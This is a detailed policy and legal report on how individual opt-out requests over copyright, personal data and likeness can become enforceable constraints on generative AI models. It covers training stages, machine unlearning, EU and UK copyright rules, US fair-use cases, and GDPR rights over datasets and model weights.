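# Turning individual opt-out requests into enforceable constraints on AI models

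## What an objection asks for and where a model can be constrained

Generative AI models produce text, images, sound or video after training on very large collections of existing material. People made most of that material for other purposes, and much of it describes or shows people who have never dealt with an AI developer. An opt-out request is an objection by a person or rightsholder to a model's use of their work, their data or their likeness, meaning their recognisable face, body or voice. Such objections usually start as a sentence in ordinary language ("leave my drawings alone"). A developer's software can act only on much narrower instructions, such as a web address to skip, a file to delete or a name to block. Translating an objection into such instructions takes several steps, and the result for the person depends heavily on the stage of making the model at which the developer applies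 them.

### From web page to answer

Developers first collect data for a model by running crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, and keeping copies of the pages. They clean and label the copies to form a dataset. *The Development of Generative Artificial Intelligence from a Copyright Perspective* (2025), a briefing by the European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), describes the stages that follow: pre-training on most of the data, fine-tuning for particular tasks, and reinforcement learning, which often needs further data.

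A model is a network of nodes in layers, and each connection between nodes has a strength, called a weight. During training, a program repeatedly feeds in examples and slightly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions. According to the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the most advanced models need billions of inputs, many of them copyright works. When training ends, the developer has a file of weights. The model runs on that file alone, so deleting the dataset afterwards does not change the model.

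Few users deal with a model's weights directly. The developer builds a system around the weights, with filters that check questions and answers. Increasingly, the system also uses retrieval, which means that it searches the web and adds the pages it finds to the user's question, and the model composes its answer from both. A page can therefore shape an answer even if nobody trained a model on it. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), which divides the whole process into eight stages, notes that developers can also use one model's outputs as training data for another, which makes the process a loop.

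Lawyers have begun to divide the process in the same way. In November 2026 an Advocate General, whose opinions do not bind the EU's Court of Justice, advised it on a dispute between Like Company and Google over news articles reused by the Gemini chatbot. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026) examines training, the trained model, the retrieval of articles and the chatbot's answer separately. Szpunar found the questions about training hypothetical because nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles, but he found that the questions about retrieval and answers could go ahead. A lack of evidence about training therefore need not defeat an objection to a chatbot's answers.

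A developer can apply an objection at four points in this process.

| Where the rule applies | What the developer does | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Skips a page or file that its owner has marked | Copies on other sites; anything already collected |
| In the dataset | Deletes matching items before training | Copies that the matching misses; models already trained |
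| In the weights | Trains again without the item, or alters the finished model | Similar outputs that the model can derive from other material; copies that outsiders have downloaded |
| At the output | Blocks or changes certain questions and answers | Whatever the weights still hold |

Removing an item from a model's weights is much harder than removing it from a dataset, where an engineer can find the item and delete it. The weights have no entry for any particular drawing or person, because each training example slightly adjusted many numbers that other examples also adjusted.

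### Three people and three demands

Three hypothetical claimants show how much objections differ. An illustrator finds copies of her drawings on twenty websites, none of which she runs. A woman appears in a group photograph that a stranger took and posted online. A man asks a chatbot about himself and reads that he went to prison for a crime that never happened.

All three might say they want to "opt out", but the phrase covers three demands. "Do not learn from this" concerns future training. "Forget this" concerns a model that already exists. "Do not produce this" concerns a model's output, regardless of what caused it. The illustrator may want all three. The man cares mostly about the last, and there may be nothing to remove from the model in his case, since the chatbot may have made up the story without any document that contained it.

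Technical research has also blurred the difference between these demands. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that researchers now use the term for two goals, removing the effect of training data and suppressing outputs, and that neither can substitute for the other.

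LinkedIn's opt-out setting satisfies a "do not learn" request but not a "forget" request. Windows Latest's *LinkedIn AI training on personal data* (2025) quotes the company's support page, which says "Opting out does not affect training that has already taken place." Smaller developers make similar promises. *EngGPT2* (2026), the technical report on the language model of the same name, gives an email address for copyright complaints and promises to exclude the data from "future model iterations", which leaves the current model unchanged.

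Making a model forget a text does not necessarily stop the model from producing it. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained language models and collected short passages that the models could finish word for word when given the first half. They then deleted those passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch, which is about the most thorough form of forgetting. The new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages verbatim. When they also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. Much of the 40% therefore seems to come from near-duplicates and fragments left in the data, which is the illustrator's problem with her twenty websites. Other passages were predictable, such as counting sequences, and a model can finish those without having seen them.

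The same is true of images. CommonCanvas is an image model trained only on images under Creative Commons licences. Bogen and colleagues show that it can still generate a recognisable Mickey Mouse, because the training set included people's own photographs of the character. Artistic style is even harder to keep out. *Opt-In Art* (2024) describes an image model trained on photographs alone and then adapted with a few examples of an artist's work. In user studies and automatic tests, it performed on a par with models trained on huge collections that included art. Leaving the illustrator's drawings out of the original training would therefore not stop a user who has a handful of them from adding her style later.

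The man's situation has a real counterpart, in which "do not produce" was met without "forget". *AI hallucinations* (2025), published by the European privacy organisation noyb, describes how ChatGPT falsely told the Norwegian Arve Hjalmar Holmen that he had murdered two of his children. The story correctly gave the number and gender of his children and the name of his home town. ChatGPT stopped repeating the accusation after OpenAI gave it web search, though noyb's complaint (2025) said only that the output might now be less likely. The search function sits outside the weights, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell what the weights still hold. In an earlier case about a public figure's wrong date of birth, according to noyb, OpenAI said it could block the data on certain prompts but could not correct it.

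Blocking a name can conflict with forgetting it. A filter has to recognise the name to stop it from appearing, so the operator may need to keep the information that the person wanted removed.

### Who has to speak first

Someone first has to decide whether a developer may use material when its owner has said nothing. An opt-out rule allows use until the owner objects, while an opt-in rule requires permission first. In *A Thousand Times No*, a panel discussion among lawyers, an industry representative and a software developer, Rendle, Archer and colleagues (2025) compare opt-out to YouTube, where music stays up unless a rightsholder complains, and opt-in to Spotify, which gets licences before it plays anything.

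Defaults matter so much because few people change them. Lawenda (2026), in *Who sets the consent signal?*, crawled 3.4 million websites under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German national domains in October 2026. The share of sites that published an opt-out from AI training ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic. Where a shop platform had switched the opt-out on for its customers, 60% to 95% of its sites carried it, compared with at most 2.1% where owners had to switch it on themselves. One platform's setting produced 78% of Czech opt-outs, and without it the Czech rate would drop to 0.84%.

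These counts are somewhat low because the lists of sites came from a web archive that leaves out sites blocking its crawler. In Slovakia, where a random sample allowed a check, the lists missed about a third of the opt-outs. Even after that correction, the great majority of sites express no objection, but this doesn't show that their owners agree. Some owners surely want to appear in AI search results, but others may not know that the setting exists. It is similarly unclear whether the owners of the Czech shops object, since they may never have noticed that their platform had refused on their behalf.

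Supporters of opt-out cite the cost of licensing. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief paid for by Meta, argues that requiring a licence for every item would be a major barrier to AI development, while an opt-out leaves rightsholders in control of their work. Biga adds that copyright still applies to what a model produces, so creators can be protected at that stage as well as in training. But an opt-out gives control only to people who know about it and can use it. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) calls the arrangement opt-in by default, because creators would have to find every copy of every work, object to every AI system, and keep doing so as the technology changes. These researchers work for Sony AI, whose parent company owns a large music catalogue, so both sides have a commercial interest. They propose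 assuming refusal unless rightsholders permit particular uses, and having the system check the conditions at each user request. A musician could then allow one kind of use and refuse another, which a single yes or no to training does not allow.

EU copyright law uses an opt-out. The UK government had planned one too, but announced in March 2026 that it no longer preferred this approach. Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* reports that only 3% of respondents to the government's consultation had backed the plan, though most responses reflected the views of rightsholders and the creative industries, and many repeated template letters.

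Large platforms often handle personal data on an opt-out basis as well. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) told LinkedIn users that they could object to AI training through a switch in their account settings. Such a switch does little for the woman in the photograph, because a stranger posted it and she has no account there.

### The path of a request

Whatever the default, a request has to get through six steps.

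1. Prove who is asking. The illustrator must show that she made the drawings, and the woman that the face is hers. Shared works are worse. Daan Archer, whose company built an opt-out system for music societies in Ireland and Finland, told the panel in Rendle and colleagues that it had to line up the rights of collecting societies, publishers and record labels.

2. Specify the target. Does the illustrator mean certain drawings, every copy of them, or her style? For photographs, Bogen and colleagues ask whether a deletion request should cover only pictures of the person alone, or also family photos and shots where the person stands in the background. The answer decides whether the woman's request reaches her picture at all.

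3. Translate the target into a technical rule. This might be a web address, a list of training items to remove, or a fingerprint, a short code computed from the content itself so that software can recognise copies. Some targets resist translation. To stop a model from drawing Spiderman, a developer could delete the known copyrighted images and miss people in Halloween costumes, or delete everything to do with comic books and spiders and lose far more than anyone asked for.

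4. Apply the rule. Somebody at the developer has to receive it first. Archer's company telephoned 180 AI companies about its opt-out system, and half of them did not pick up.

5. Check the result, in the dataset, in the model or in its answers, depending on where the developer applied the rule.

6. Settle disputes. The photographer may want the group picture to stay available, and so may the other people in it. Somebody else may share the accused man's name and object to a block on it.

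A failure at an early step undermines every later step. For example, if the illustrator lists one web address but nineteen other sites host the same drawing, a developer can comply fully with her request and still train on the drawing.

### What "enforceable" means

A constraint is enforceable when the developer has a duty to follow it, when someone can detect a breach, and when a breach has a consequence. Many existing arrangements lack at least one of these. The most common website signal, a file called robots.txt that lists what crawlers may fetch, creates no duty by itself. The EUIPO briefing compared the measures that rightsholders use to reserve their works from mining and described them as "just informative", with none supporting enforcement. The duty has to come from law, such as the EU's AI Act, which obliges providers of general-purpose models to identify and respect copyright opt-outs.

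Whether people can tell if a developer has honored their objection depends on what they asked for. The accused man can check by typing his name into the chatbot, but the illustrator cannot look inside a private dataset to verify a developer's assurance that it has removed her drawings. Many respondents told the UK government that effective enforcement would first require developers to disclose how they train their models.

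Consequences can be slow even when the duty and the breach are fairly clear. Holmen's complaint relied on the EU rule that personal data must be accurate, and he had the false answer in writing. He asked the Norwegian regulator to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggested a fine. OpenAI responded that the case concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. The Irish regulator took over as lead authority. Twenty months after the filing, noyb still listed the case as pending.

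## When a copyright opt-out is legally binding

Under European Union copyright law, an objection to AI training can bind a developer if it is a rights reservation. This is an express statement that others may not use a work for text and data mining (TDM), the automated analysis of large amounts of content, and only a rightsholder can make one. The illustrator qualifies because she owns the copyright in her drawings. The woman in the group photograph does not, because the copyright normally belongs to the stranger who took the picture. The man whom a chatbot falsely called a criminal does not qualify either, because he has no work in which to reserve rights.

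### Three layers of EU rules

Copying a protected work normally requires the owner's permission. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive (Directive 2019/790) lifts that requirement for copies made for text and data mining (TDM), including commercial TDM. Szpunar quotes the Directive's definition of TDM, which covers "any automated analytical technique" for analysing digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. The EU adopted this wording more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, and lawyers have argued ever since about how far it covers the training of generative models.

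A developer that relies on Article 4 needs lawful access to the work and may keep its copies only as long as the mining requires. It also loses the exception if the rightsholder has reserved the use. Under Article 4(3), the rightsholder must make the reservation expressly and "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content online. The Directive's preamble gives metadata and a website's terms and conditions as examples of machine-readable means. The inclusion of terms and conditions has caused a good deal of litigation, because most are written in prose for people to read.

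A valid reservation removes the developer's defence. If the developer copies the work anyway, it commits ordinary copyright infringement, and the rightsholder can ask a national court for an injunction and damages. She still has to prove that the developer copied her work. A reservation published today does not make last year's copying unlawful. A separate exception in Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research even if the rightsholder objects.

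The EU's AI Act adds a duty that does not depend on a lawsuit. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and in particular for identifying and respecting reservations under Article 4(3), "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The duty covers open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download and run. According to the Act's preamble, it applies to any model on the EU market, wherever the developer trained it. Because the duty is to have and follow a policy, missing a single drawing would probably not breach it. The Act also gives the illustrator no claim to compensation, and she depends on the European Commission to enforce the duty.

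The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, describes what a copyright policy should contain. In Measure 1.3, signatories promise to use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, and to respect other machine-readable protocols that a standards body has adopted or that are technically workable and widely used by rightsholders. The Commission has been drawing up a list of these other protocols. The measure covers crawling by a company or on its behalf, so it is less useful when a developer downloads a dataset that somebody else compiled.

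Signing the Code is voluntary, and Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 53(1)(c) and show the Commission that it does so by other means. Signing does not protect a company from copyright claims, because the Code does not change the Directive.

| Rule | Who must follow it | Who can enforce it | Possible consequence | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 of the Directive | Anyone who copies protected works for mining in the EU | Rightsholders, in national courts | Injunction and damages | June 2021, the deadline for national laws |
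| Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market | The European Commission | A fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; an order to restrict or withdraw the model | August 2025 for new models, August 2027 for those already on the market; fines since August 2026 |
| Measure 1.3 of the Code | Companies that signed it | The Commission, when it supervises Article 53 | No separate penalty, but the Commission considers a company's commitments when it sets a fine | On signing, from mid-2025 |

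### When a sentence counts as machine-readable

In the leading case on Article 4(3), the photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit organisation that built a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs (Zeitgeistish, *Fotos für KI-Training*, 2026). In 2021, LAION downloaded one of his pictures from a stock agency's website to check whether the image matched its description. The agency's terms of use, written in ordinary English, prohibited automated programs from accessing the site.

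The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024. It found that LAION had made the copy for scientific research, so a reservation of rights could not have made it unlawful. The judges also discussed the general exception for text and data mining, and suggested that terms in ordinary language might well be machine-readable because software could now interpret them.

According to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*, two of the court's other remarks would help creators. The first was that Kneschke could rely on the agency's opt-out, even though the agency was only a licensee, because only the agency could place a reservation on its website. The second was that the opt-out did not have to refer to a particular law. The agency's terms dated from January 2021, before Germany's commercial mining exception came into force that June. For the illustrator, the first remark means that a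 gallery or agency that sells her work can object for her. It does not help with a site that copied her drawings without asking, because that site has no rights to reserve.

In December 2025 the Hanseatic Higher Regional Court in Hamburg dismissed Kneschke's appeal and took a stricter view of the terms. The research exception was again enough to decide the case, but the law firm Freshfields suggests that the court also examined the opt-out to make its judgment harder to overturn. The court held the opt-out invalid because it was not satisfied that software in 2021, when LAION made its copy, could reliably act on a prohibition in ordinary prose. In *AI and copyright*, the lawyer Begoña González Otero explains that an automated process must be able to detect the opt-out and act on it without human interpretation.

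If the test depends on the date of copying, the same sentence in a website's terms of use could be invalid for a copy made in 2021 and valid for one made in 2026, because language models can now read such terms quite well. González Otero argues that this would be a mistake. A language model's reading of a contract is probabilistic, so nobody could verify whether a developer had complied, and neither side would know in advance which reservations were valid. This objection is serious, but accepting it would hurt people who wrote a clear "no" in the only place they could. A developer whose product summarises contracts would also struggle to argue that its crawler cannot understand one.

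Courts elsewhere have not agreed on a standard. González Otero contrasts a Dutch ruling with a Danish one. The Dutch court, in *DPG Media v HowardsHome*, leaned towards asking whether software could detect and process the reservation in practice, while the Danish court, in *BoligPortal v ReData*, accepted text in a policy on a public web page. Under the Danish approach, almost any reservation published online would count as machine-readable. A reservation that is binding in Copenhagen could therefore be ineffective in Hamburg.

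Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, heard the photograph case on 3 September 2026, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Fotograf klagt am Bundesgerichtshof gegen KI-Training* (2026). Zeitgeistish gives 17 December as the date for the decision. The judgment could again rest on the research exception, which would leave the dispute about terms of use unresolved.

### Lyrics inside a model

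Kneschke's case was about a copy in a dataset, but in November 2025 the Munich Regional Court considered copies in a trained model. GEMA, which manages rights for German songwriters and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT produced the lyrics largely word for word in response to simple prompts.

The court concluded from these answers that the model had memorised the songs, meaning that it had stored them closely enough for someone to extract them. The songs had been in the training data, and the answers were too long and too close to the original lyrics to be a coincidence. The court held that the model's numerical weights contained a copy in the legal sense if a user could make the lyrics appear with a simple prompt, even though the lyrics were spread across the weights and no engineer could point to them.

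The court then held that the mining exception did not cover this copy. Article 4 permits copies that a developer makes to analyse works, such as those in a training dataset. A lasting copy of a song in the model goes beyond analysis and interferes with the songwriter's ability to sell the song. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, rejecting its argument that the users who typed the prompts were to blame. The judgment was open to appeal.

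On this reasoning, a rightsholder whose work a model has memorised doesn't need an opt-out, because no exception covered the developer in the first place. But few rightsholders can prove memorisation. GEMA could because the songs were famous and the model's output reproduced them. A drawing that appeared a handful of times among billions of images will usually leave no such evidence.

### What Szpunar advised in *Like Company*

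The first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice arose from a chatbot's summary of an article. The Hungarian web portal operator Like Company had published the article, which was about a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) reports that when somebody asked Google's Gemini for a summary, it described a pool 25 metres long and critics who feared for the animals, neither of which was in the article.

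Like Company sued under the press publishers' right, a separate right over the online use of news publications, and did not claim copyright in the articles. The Budapest court sent four questions to the EU Court of Justice, two about training and two about the chatbot's answers. The European Copyright Society, a group of copyright scholars, had said the facts in the reference were murky and urged the judges to be cautious.

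In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Szpunar considered both training questions hypothetical: whether training falls under the publisher's exclusive right to copy its articles, and whether the mining exception permits it. He cited the lack of evidence that Google had trained Gemini on these articles. He also reasoned that the publishers' right covers only "online use" of a press publication, and that training is not such a use.

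Szpunar answered the questions anyway, but warned that some of his views were provisional. He wrote that Article 4 generally permits developers to train language models on protected works. KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026) sets out the limits he attached: developers may not use obviously illegal sources such as pirate libraries, may not get around technical protection, and must respect machine-readable reservations. He named robots.txt as a common way to make such a reservation, along with Google-Extended, Google's own setting for the same file. He thought even terms of use could be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. This view is more generous to creators than the Hamburg appeal ruling, but the two are compatible because Szpunar was describing today's crawlers and the Hamburg judges were describing those of 2021.

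The more contested part of his reasoning concerns the three-step test, a rule in international and EU law that limits every copyright exception. An exception must apply only in special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. Szpunar concluded that the test does not prevent training. IPKat's *TDM exceptions don't allow all unlicensed AI development* (2025) had argued that neither the mining exceptions nor the three-step test allows all unlicensed AI development. The disagreement depends largely on whether selling works for training is now a normal way to exploit them. Szpunar accepted that a market for training licences exists and that free training would reduce licensing income, which gives his critics some support.

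The Advocate General was stricter on retrieval. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on his opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), the publisher's right to control copying can apply when the chatbot reaches the article unlawfully, for instance by getting around a paywall. It can also apply when the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. Anyone may still repeat the facts. The provider is responsible for reuse of the wording if it is inherent in the provider's business model or if the provider has failed to take credible and effective measures against it.

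Like Company would probably lose on this test, because an answer full of invented details does not reproduce the article. The opinion helps other publishers more, because Szpunar rejected Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles freely accessible have implicitly agreed to let chatbots reuse them. The judges are deliberating, and the Court has not set a date for the judgment.

### The United Kingdom and the United States

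The UK has no equivalent of Article 4. Its mining exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies protected works in the UK to train a commercial model generally needs a licence, whether or not the owner has objected. The government preferred a broad exception with an opt-out when it launched a consultation in December 2024, but it dropped that preference in its March 2026 report, so the existing law continues to apply. IP Helpdesk's *United Kingdom opts for an opt-out model on copyright and AI* (2026), from an advice service of the European Commission, contradicts that report by describing the opt-out as the government's preferred option.

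As written, this is better for creators than the EU rule, but a developer can avoid it by training abroad, as the photo agency Getty Images found when it sued Stability AI in London over the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it lacked evidence that any had taken place in the UK. It was left with the argument that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country.

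The High Court rejected Getty's argument in November 2025, a week before the Munich ruling on lyrics. The judge held that Stable Diffusion's weights do not store or reproduce the photographs, and that an object which has never contained a copy cannot be an infringing copy. The two cases involved different evidence as well as different law, so the judgments are less contradictory than they look. GEMA had shown a model reproducing the lyrics of particular songs, whereas Getty's argument did not depend on the model holding any photograph. The High Court later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

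In the United States, no statute lets a rightsholder opt out of AI training. Developers rely on fair use, a general defence that courts apply case by case. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the work's market. An author's objection is not one of these factors. Verfassungsblog (2025) contrasts this approach with the EU's specific exceptions and notes that two lower courts had accepted fair use for training.

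One of those cases was *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which three authors brought in California. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training language models on books was fair use, as was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought, but that downloading millions of pirated books to build a permanent library was not. In the other case, *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta mainly because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, and said that authors with better evidence could win future cases.

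Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books. It agreed to destroy the pirated files but was not required to delete, retrain or alter any model. The settlement gave authors no way to refuse future training, though they kept the right to sue over later conduct and over what the models produce. Only books with a timely US copyright registration qualified, which excluded most of the titles Anthropic had downloaded.

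A large payment that leaves the model unchanged does not satisfy someone who wants the model to forget their work. The size of the payment may still influence how companies obtain books, since Anthropic was liable because of where its copies came from. An author's refusal would not have changed the judge's analysis of training.

### Who should carry the burden

Critics of the EU rule object that it makes creators responsible for opting out. González Otero points out that robots.txt helps only people who control a website, and doesn't protect a picture that circulates through marketplaces, messages or shared folders. She warns that Article 4(3) could be effective for large companies but weak for individuals. Robots.txt also doesn't let the illustrator protect drawings on other people's websites.

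Even owners with a website may be harmed by objecting. Szpunar argued that his reading of the law leaves publishers "in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, the competition scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026) points to counter-evidence in the same opinion, where Szpunar notes that Google uses the same bots for its search engine and its chatbot, so blocking them may affect how a site appears in search results. Schrepel argues that a publisher that refuses could lose most of its readers, while the chatbot uses another publisher's article. This matters most for retrieval. For training, a publisher can use Google-Extended, and the Code of Practice encourages signatories with a search engine to ensure that opting out of training does not harm a site's place in search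 results.

Defenders of the opt-out reply that a permission rule would stop much lawful mining. The definition of TDM covers far more than chatbots, including software that searches medical papers for drug interactions. Many old or anonymous works have no owner to ask. Biga adds that legal limits on mining can make it impossible or too risky to digitise local archives, so countries with strict rules lose the chance to build models that understand their own language and culture. Szpunar also thought that individual licences would involve considerable transaction costs.

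The reply is convincing for mining in general but weaker for generative models. Legislators could require permission for generative training without changing the rules for other kinds of analysis. High transaction costs are a reason to avoid millions of separate contracts, but not to make the use free. Szpunar himself mentioned that a tariff may work better than individual deals when such costs are high. The European Copyright Society (2025) has asked the Commission to look at ways of paying creators, including a legal right to remuneration. Payment would help illustrators who object to the lost income, but not those who simply don't want their work in the model.

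Biga concedes that no rule can give both developers and rightsholders everything they want, and that an opt-out works only with clear criteria for a valid reservation, which in practice means standard, machine-readable criteria. The two camps largely agree on this.

A non-binding European Parliament resolution of 10 March 2026 calls for stricter transparency and for a rebuttable presumption of infringement against developers that do not disclose their training data. A court would then assume that such a developer had used the claimant's work unlawfully unless the developer proved otherwise. The resolution also calls for a European register of the works used in training and of their creators' opt-outs, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament urges new rules to protect creative works from AI training* (2026). The presumption would leave the opt-out default in place, but it could help claimants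 such as Like Company that have no evidence of what a developer trained on. Biga counts such a presumption among the major barriers to AI development.

Any change to the law must start with a proposal from the Commission, which held a targeted consultation on copyright in autumn 2026. *Key Issues* (2026), Creative Commons' list of points for that consultation, describes an opt-out that works badly for both sides. Rightsholders have no agreed standard and see crawlers ignore robots.txt, while people who want to comply struggle to find out whether a work is protected and whether its owner has opted out. Creative Commons proposes a common standard and an EU registry of opt-outs, an idea the EU has already begun to study. It also wants a broader research exception that would let more projects mine works even if their owners have opted out.

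## What a person can demand over personal data or likeness

The woman in the group photograph and the man falsely called a criminal have no copyright to rely on, but both can make demands under European data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, known as the data subject. A recognisable face in a photograph counts, whoever took the picture, and so does a false statement about a named person. The regulation's duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. For a training dataset, that is usually the AI developer.

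Unlike a rights reservation, a data protection request does not have to be machine-readable, and people can make one after training has finished. However, the controller often has valid grounds to refuse it.

### Objection and erasure

A controller needs a legal basis for using personal data, and its choice of basis affects which rights people have. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national data protection authorities agree common positions, adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). The draft treats consent as an unlikely basis, because a developer that scrapes the web has no contact with most of the people whose data it collects. The lack of a robots.txt file on a website does not count as consent either.

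Private developers usually rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis for using personal data. The interest must be lawful and clearly defined, the developer must need the data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

Article 21 lets people object to processing on this basis for reasons related to their particular situation. The controller must then stop unless it has compelling legitimate grounds to continue. The woman may therefore have to explain how the use of her picture affects her, whereas an illustrator who reserves her rights doesn't have to give a reason.

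Article 17, the right to erasure, requires a controller to delete personal data in certain cases, such as after a successful objection. The French data protection authority, CNIL, gives the example of a dataset that contains sensitive information about someone without a legal exception to justify it.

People can use these rights only if they know that a developer has their data. The GDPR normally requires a controller to tell them, unless this would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. The EDPB's draft illustrates this exception with two developers. One scrapes 20 years of social media pages and forums that contain no direct identifiers, and may instead publish a general notice on its website. The other collects posts from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their names and email addresses, and must inform each of them. Most web-scale training resembles the first example, so a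 person whose data is scraped for it will probably never receive a message that they could answer with an objection.

A request can also be misunderstood because "my data" could mean data in the dataset or in the model. CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) applies these rights to the dataset, and to the model if it is not anonymous. It recommends that developers tell people how they have interpreted a request, especially if they will delete something from the dataset but leave the existing model unchanged.

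### When the developer cannot find the person

Developers rarely need to know who is in their training data. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller need not keep or acquire identifying information just to comply with the regulation. If it can show that it cannot identify someone, the rights in Articles 15 to 20, including erasure, do not apply unless that person supplies enough information to be identified.

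This rule has a sound purpose. The CNIL gives the example of an organisation that blurs the faces in photographs to protect privacy. It would make no sense to require it to keep the original faces so that people could later ask for their removal. But the rule also helps a developer whose dataset is too large and disorderly to search.

Article 11's exemption does not cover the right to object, which is in Article 21. But Article 12 still lets a controller refuse an objection, like any of the other requests, if it demonstrates that it cannot identify the person.

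People can get around this problem by helping the developer search. The CNIL suggests that they could provide a picture, a recording or their online username, which the developer may use only to handle the request. The developer may ask for proof of identity only if it has reasonable doubts about who the person is. For text, a developer could ask for the addresses of the web pages concerned and keep an index of the pages it scraped. The CNIL does not require such an index, so whether a request can succeed depends partly on what records the developer chose to keep.

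This means the woman has to send a photograph of her face to a company that she wants to stop using such photographs. She also has to suspect first that her picture is in the dataset.

Searching a model is harder still. The CNIL recommends that developers first look for the person in the training data, if they still have it, and then test whether the model has memorised what they find. They should prepare prompts for this test, and can also ask the person for prompts that reveal the data. If the tests find nothing but developers cannot rule out memorisation, they should tell the person that.

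A chatbot's answer about a person does not prove that the model memorised anything about them. The model may have made the answer up, or the chatbot may have found it through a web search or in a connected database. If the chatbot looked it up, the person may need to complain to a different company, because whoever added the search function or database is responsible for what it supplies.

### Telling those who already have a copy

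AI developers often share datasets and models, so when one company deletes data, many copies may remain elsewhere. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, a controller that corrects, erases or restricts personal data must tell each recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. This duty applies when data is erased after a successful objection, though the objection alone does not trigger it.

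The CNIL proposes ways to extend deletions to copies of a dataset or model that have already been distributed. A dataset's publisher can log downloads or distribute the data through an interface that tracks users, and its licence can require users to apply later deletions. A model's developer can issue an updated version, require customers by contract to use it, and encourage people with older versions to delete them.

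These measures work best with paying customers. If anyone can download a dataset or an open-weight model without giving a name, the publisher may not know whom to tell. Under the EDPB's draft, an organisation that scrapes a dataset and a developer that later trains on it are also usually separate controllers. The scraper is not, in principle, responsible for the developer's use, so a person may have to send a separate request to each.

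### Whether a model contains personal data

Regulators have disagreed about whether a model's weights can be personal data. If weights cannot be personal data, people's rights cover the training dataset and the chatbot's answers but not the model itself, so nobody can use Article 17 of the GDPR to demand a change to the weights.

Hamburg's data protection authority, the HmbBfDI, argued for this view in *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (July 2024). Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are fragments usually shorter than a word. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the same fragments occur in many other words. Training records how likely fragments are to follow each other in different contexts. According to the HmbBfDI, neither the fragments nor these relationships are information about a particular Mia Müller.

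In response to researchers who had extracted personal details from models, the authority argued that a plausible detail in a model's output may be a coincidence, and that confirming it came from the training data generally requires access to that data. It added that such attacks take expertise and money. Under EU case law, information is personal only if someone could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used, which excludes means that require disproportionate effort.

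Five months later, the EDPB (2024) rejected the general claim in Opinion 28/2024, finding that information from training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even though it looks nothing like the original. Regulators must therefore judge each model separately. To accept that a model is anonymous, they need sufficient evidence that nobody using reasonable means could extract personal data about the people in the training data, and that the model's answers do not relate to those people. Some models cannot count as anonymous, such as one fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to imitate it.

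In *Stellungnahme zur Konsultation der BfDI zum datenschutzkonformen Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten*, a submission to Germany's federal data protection commissioner, the law professor Pesch (2025) argues that research has made the Hamburg position outdated. Researchers have extracted training data, including personal data, from all the relevant pre-trained language models, and asking "Who is ..." can be enough to get a chatbot to reveal it. Pesch also reports, citing two independent sources, that the Hamburg authority explicitly abandoned its position at a court hearing in Cologne about Meta.

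For large public chatbots, the EDPB's position is more persuasive. The legal test is whether someone can get information about Mia Müller out of the weights, even if, as the Hamburg paper explains well, nobody can look her up in them. The CNIL likewise considers that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data, especially about public figures. The answer may differ for a small model with a narrow task. Pesch accepts that even a model that leaks some training data can be legally anonymous if nobody is reasonably likely to identify a person from it.

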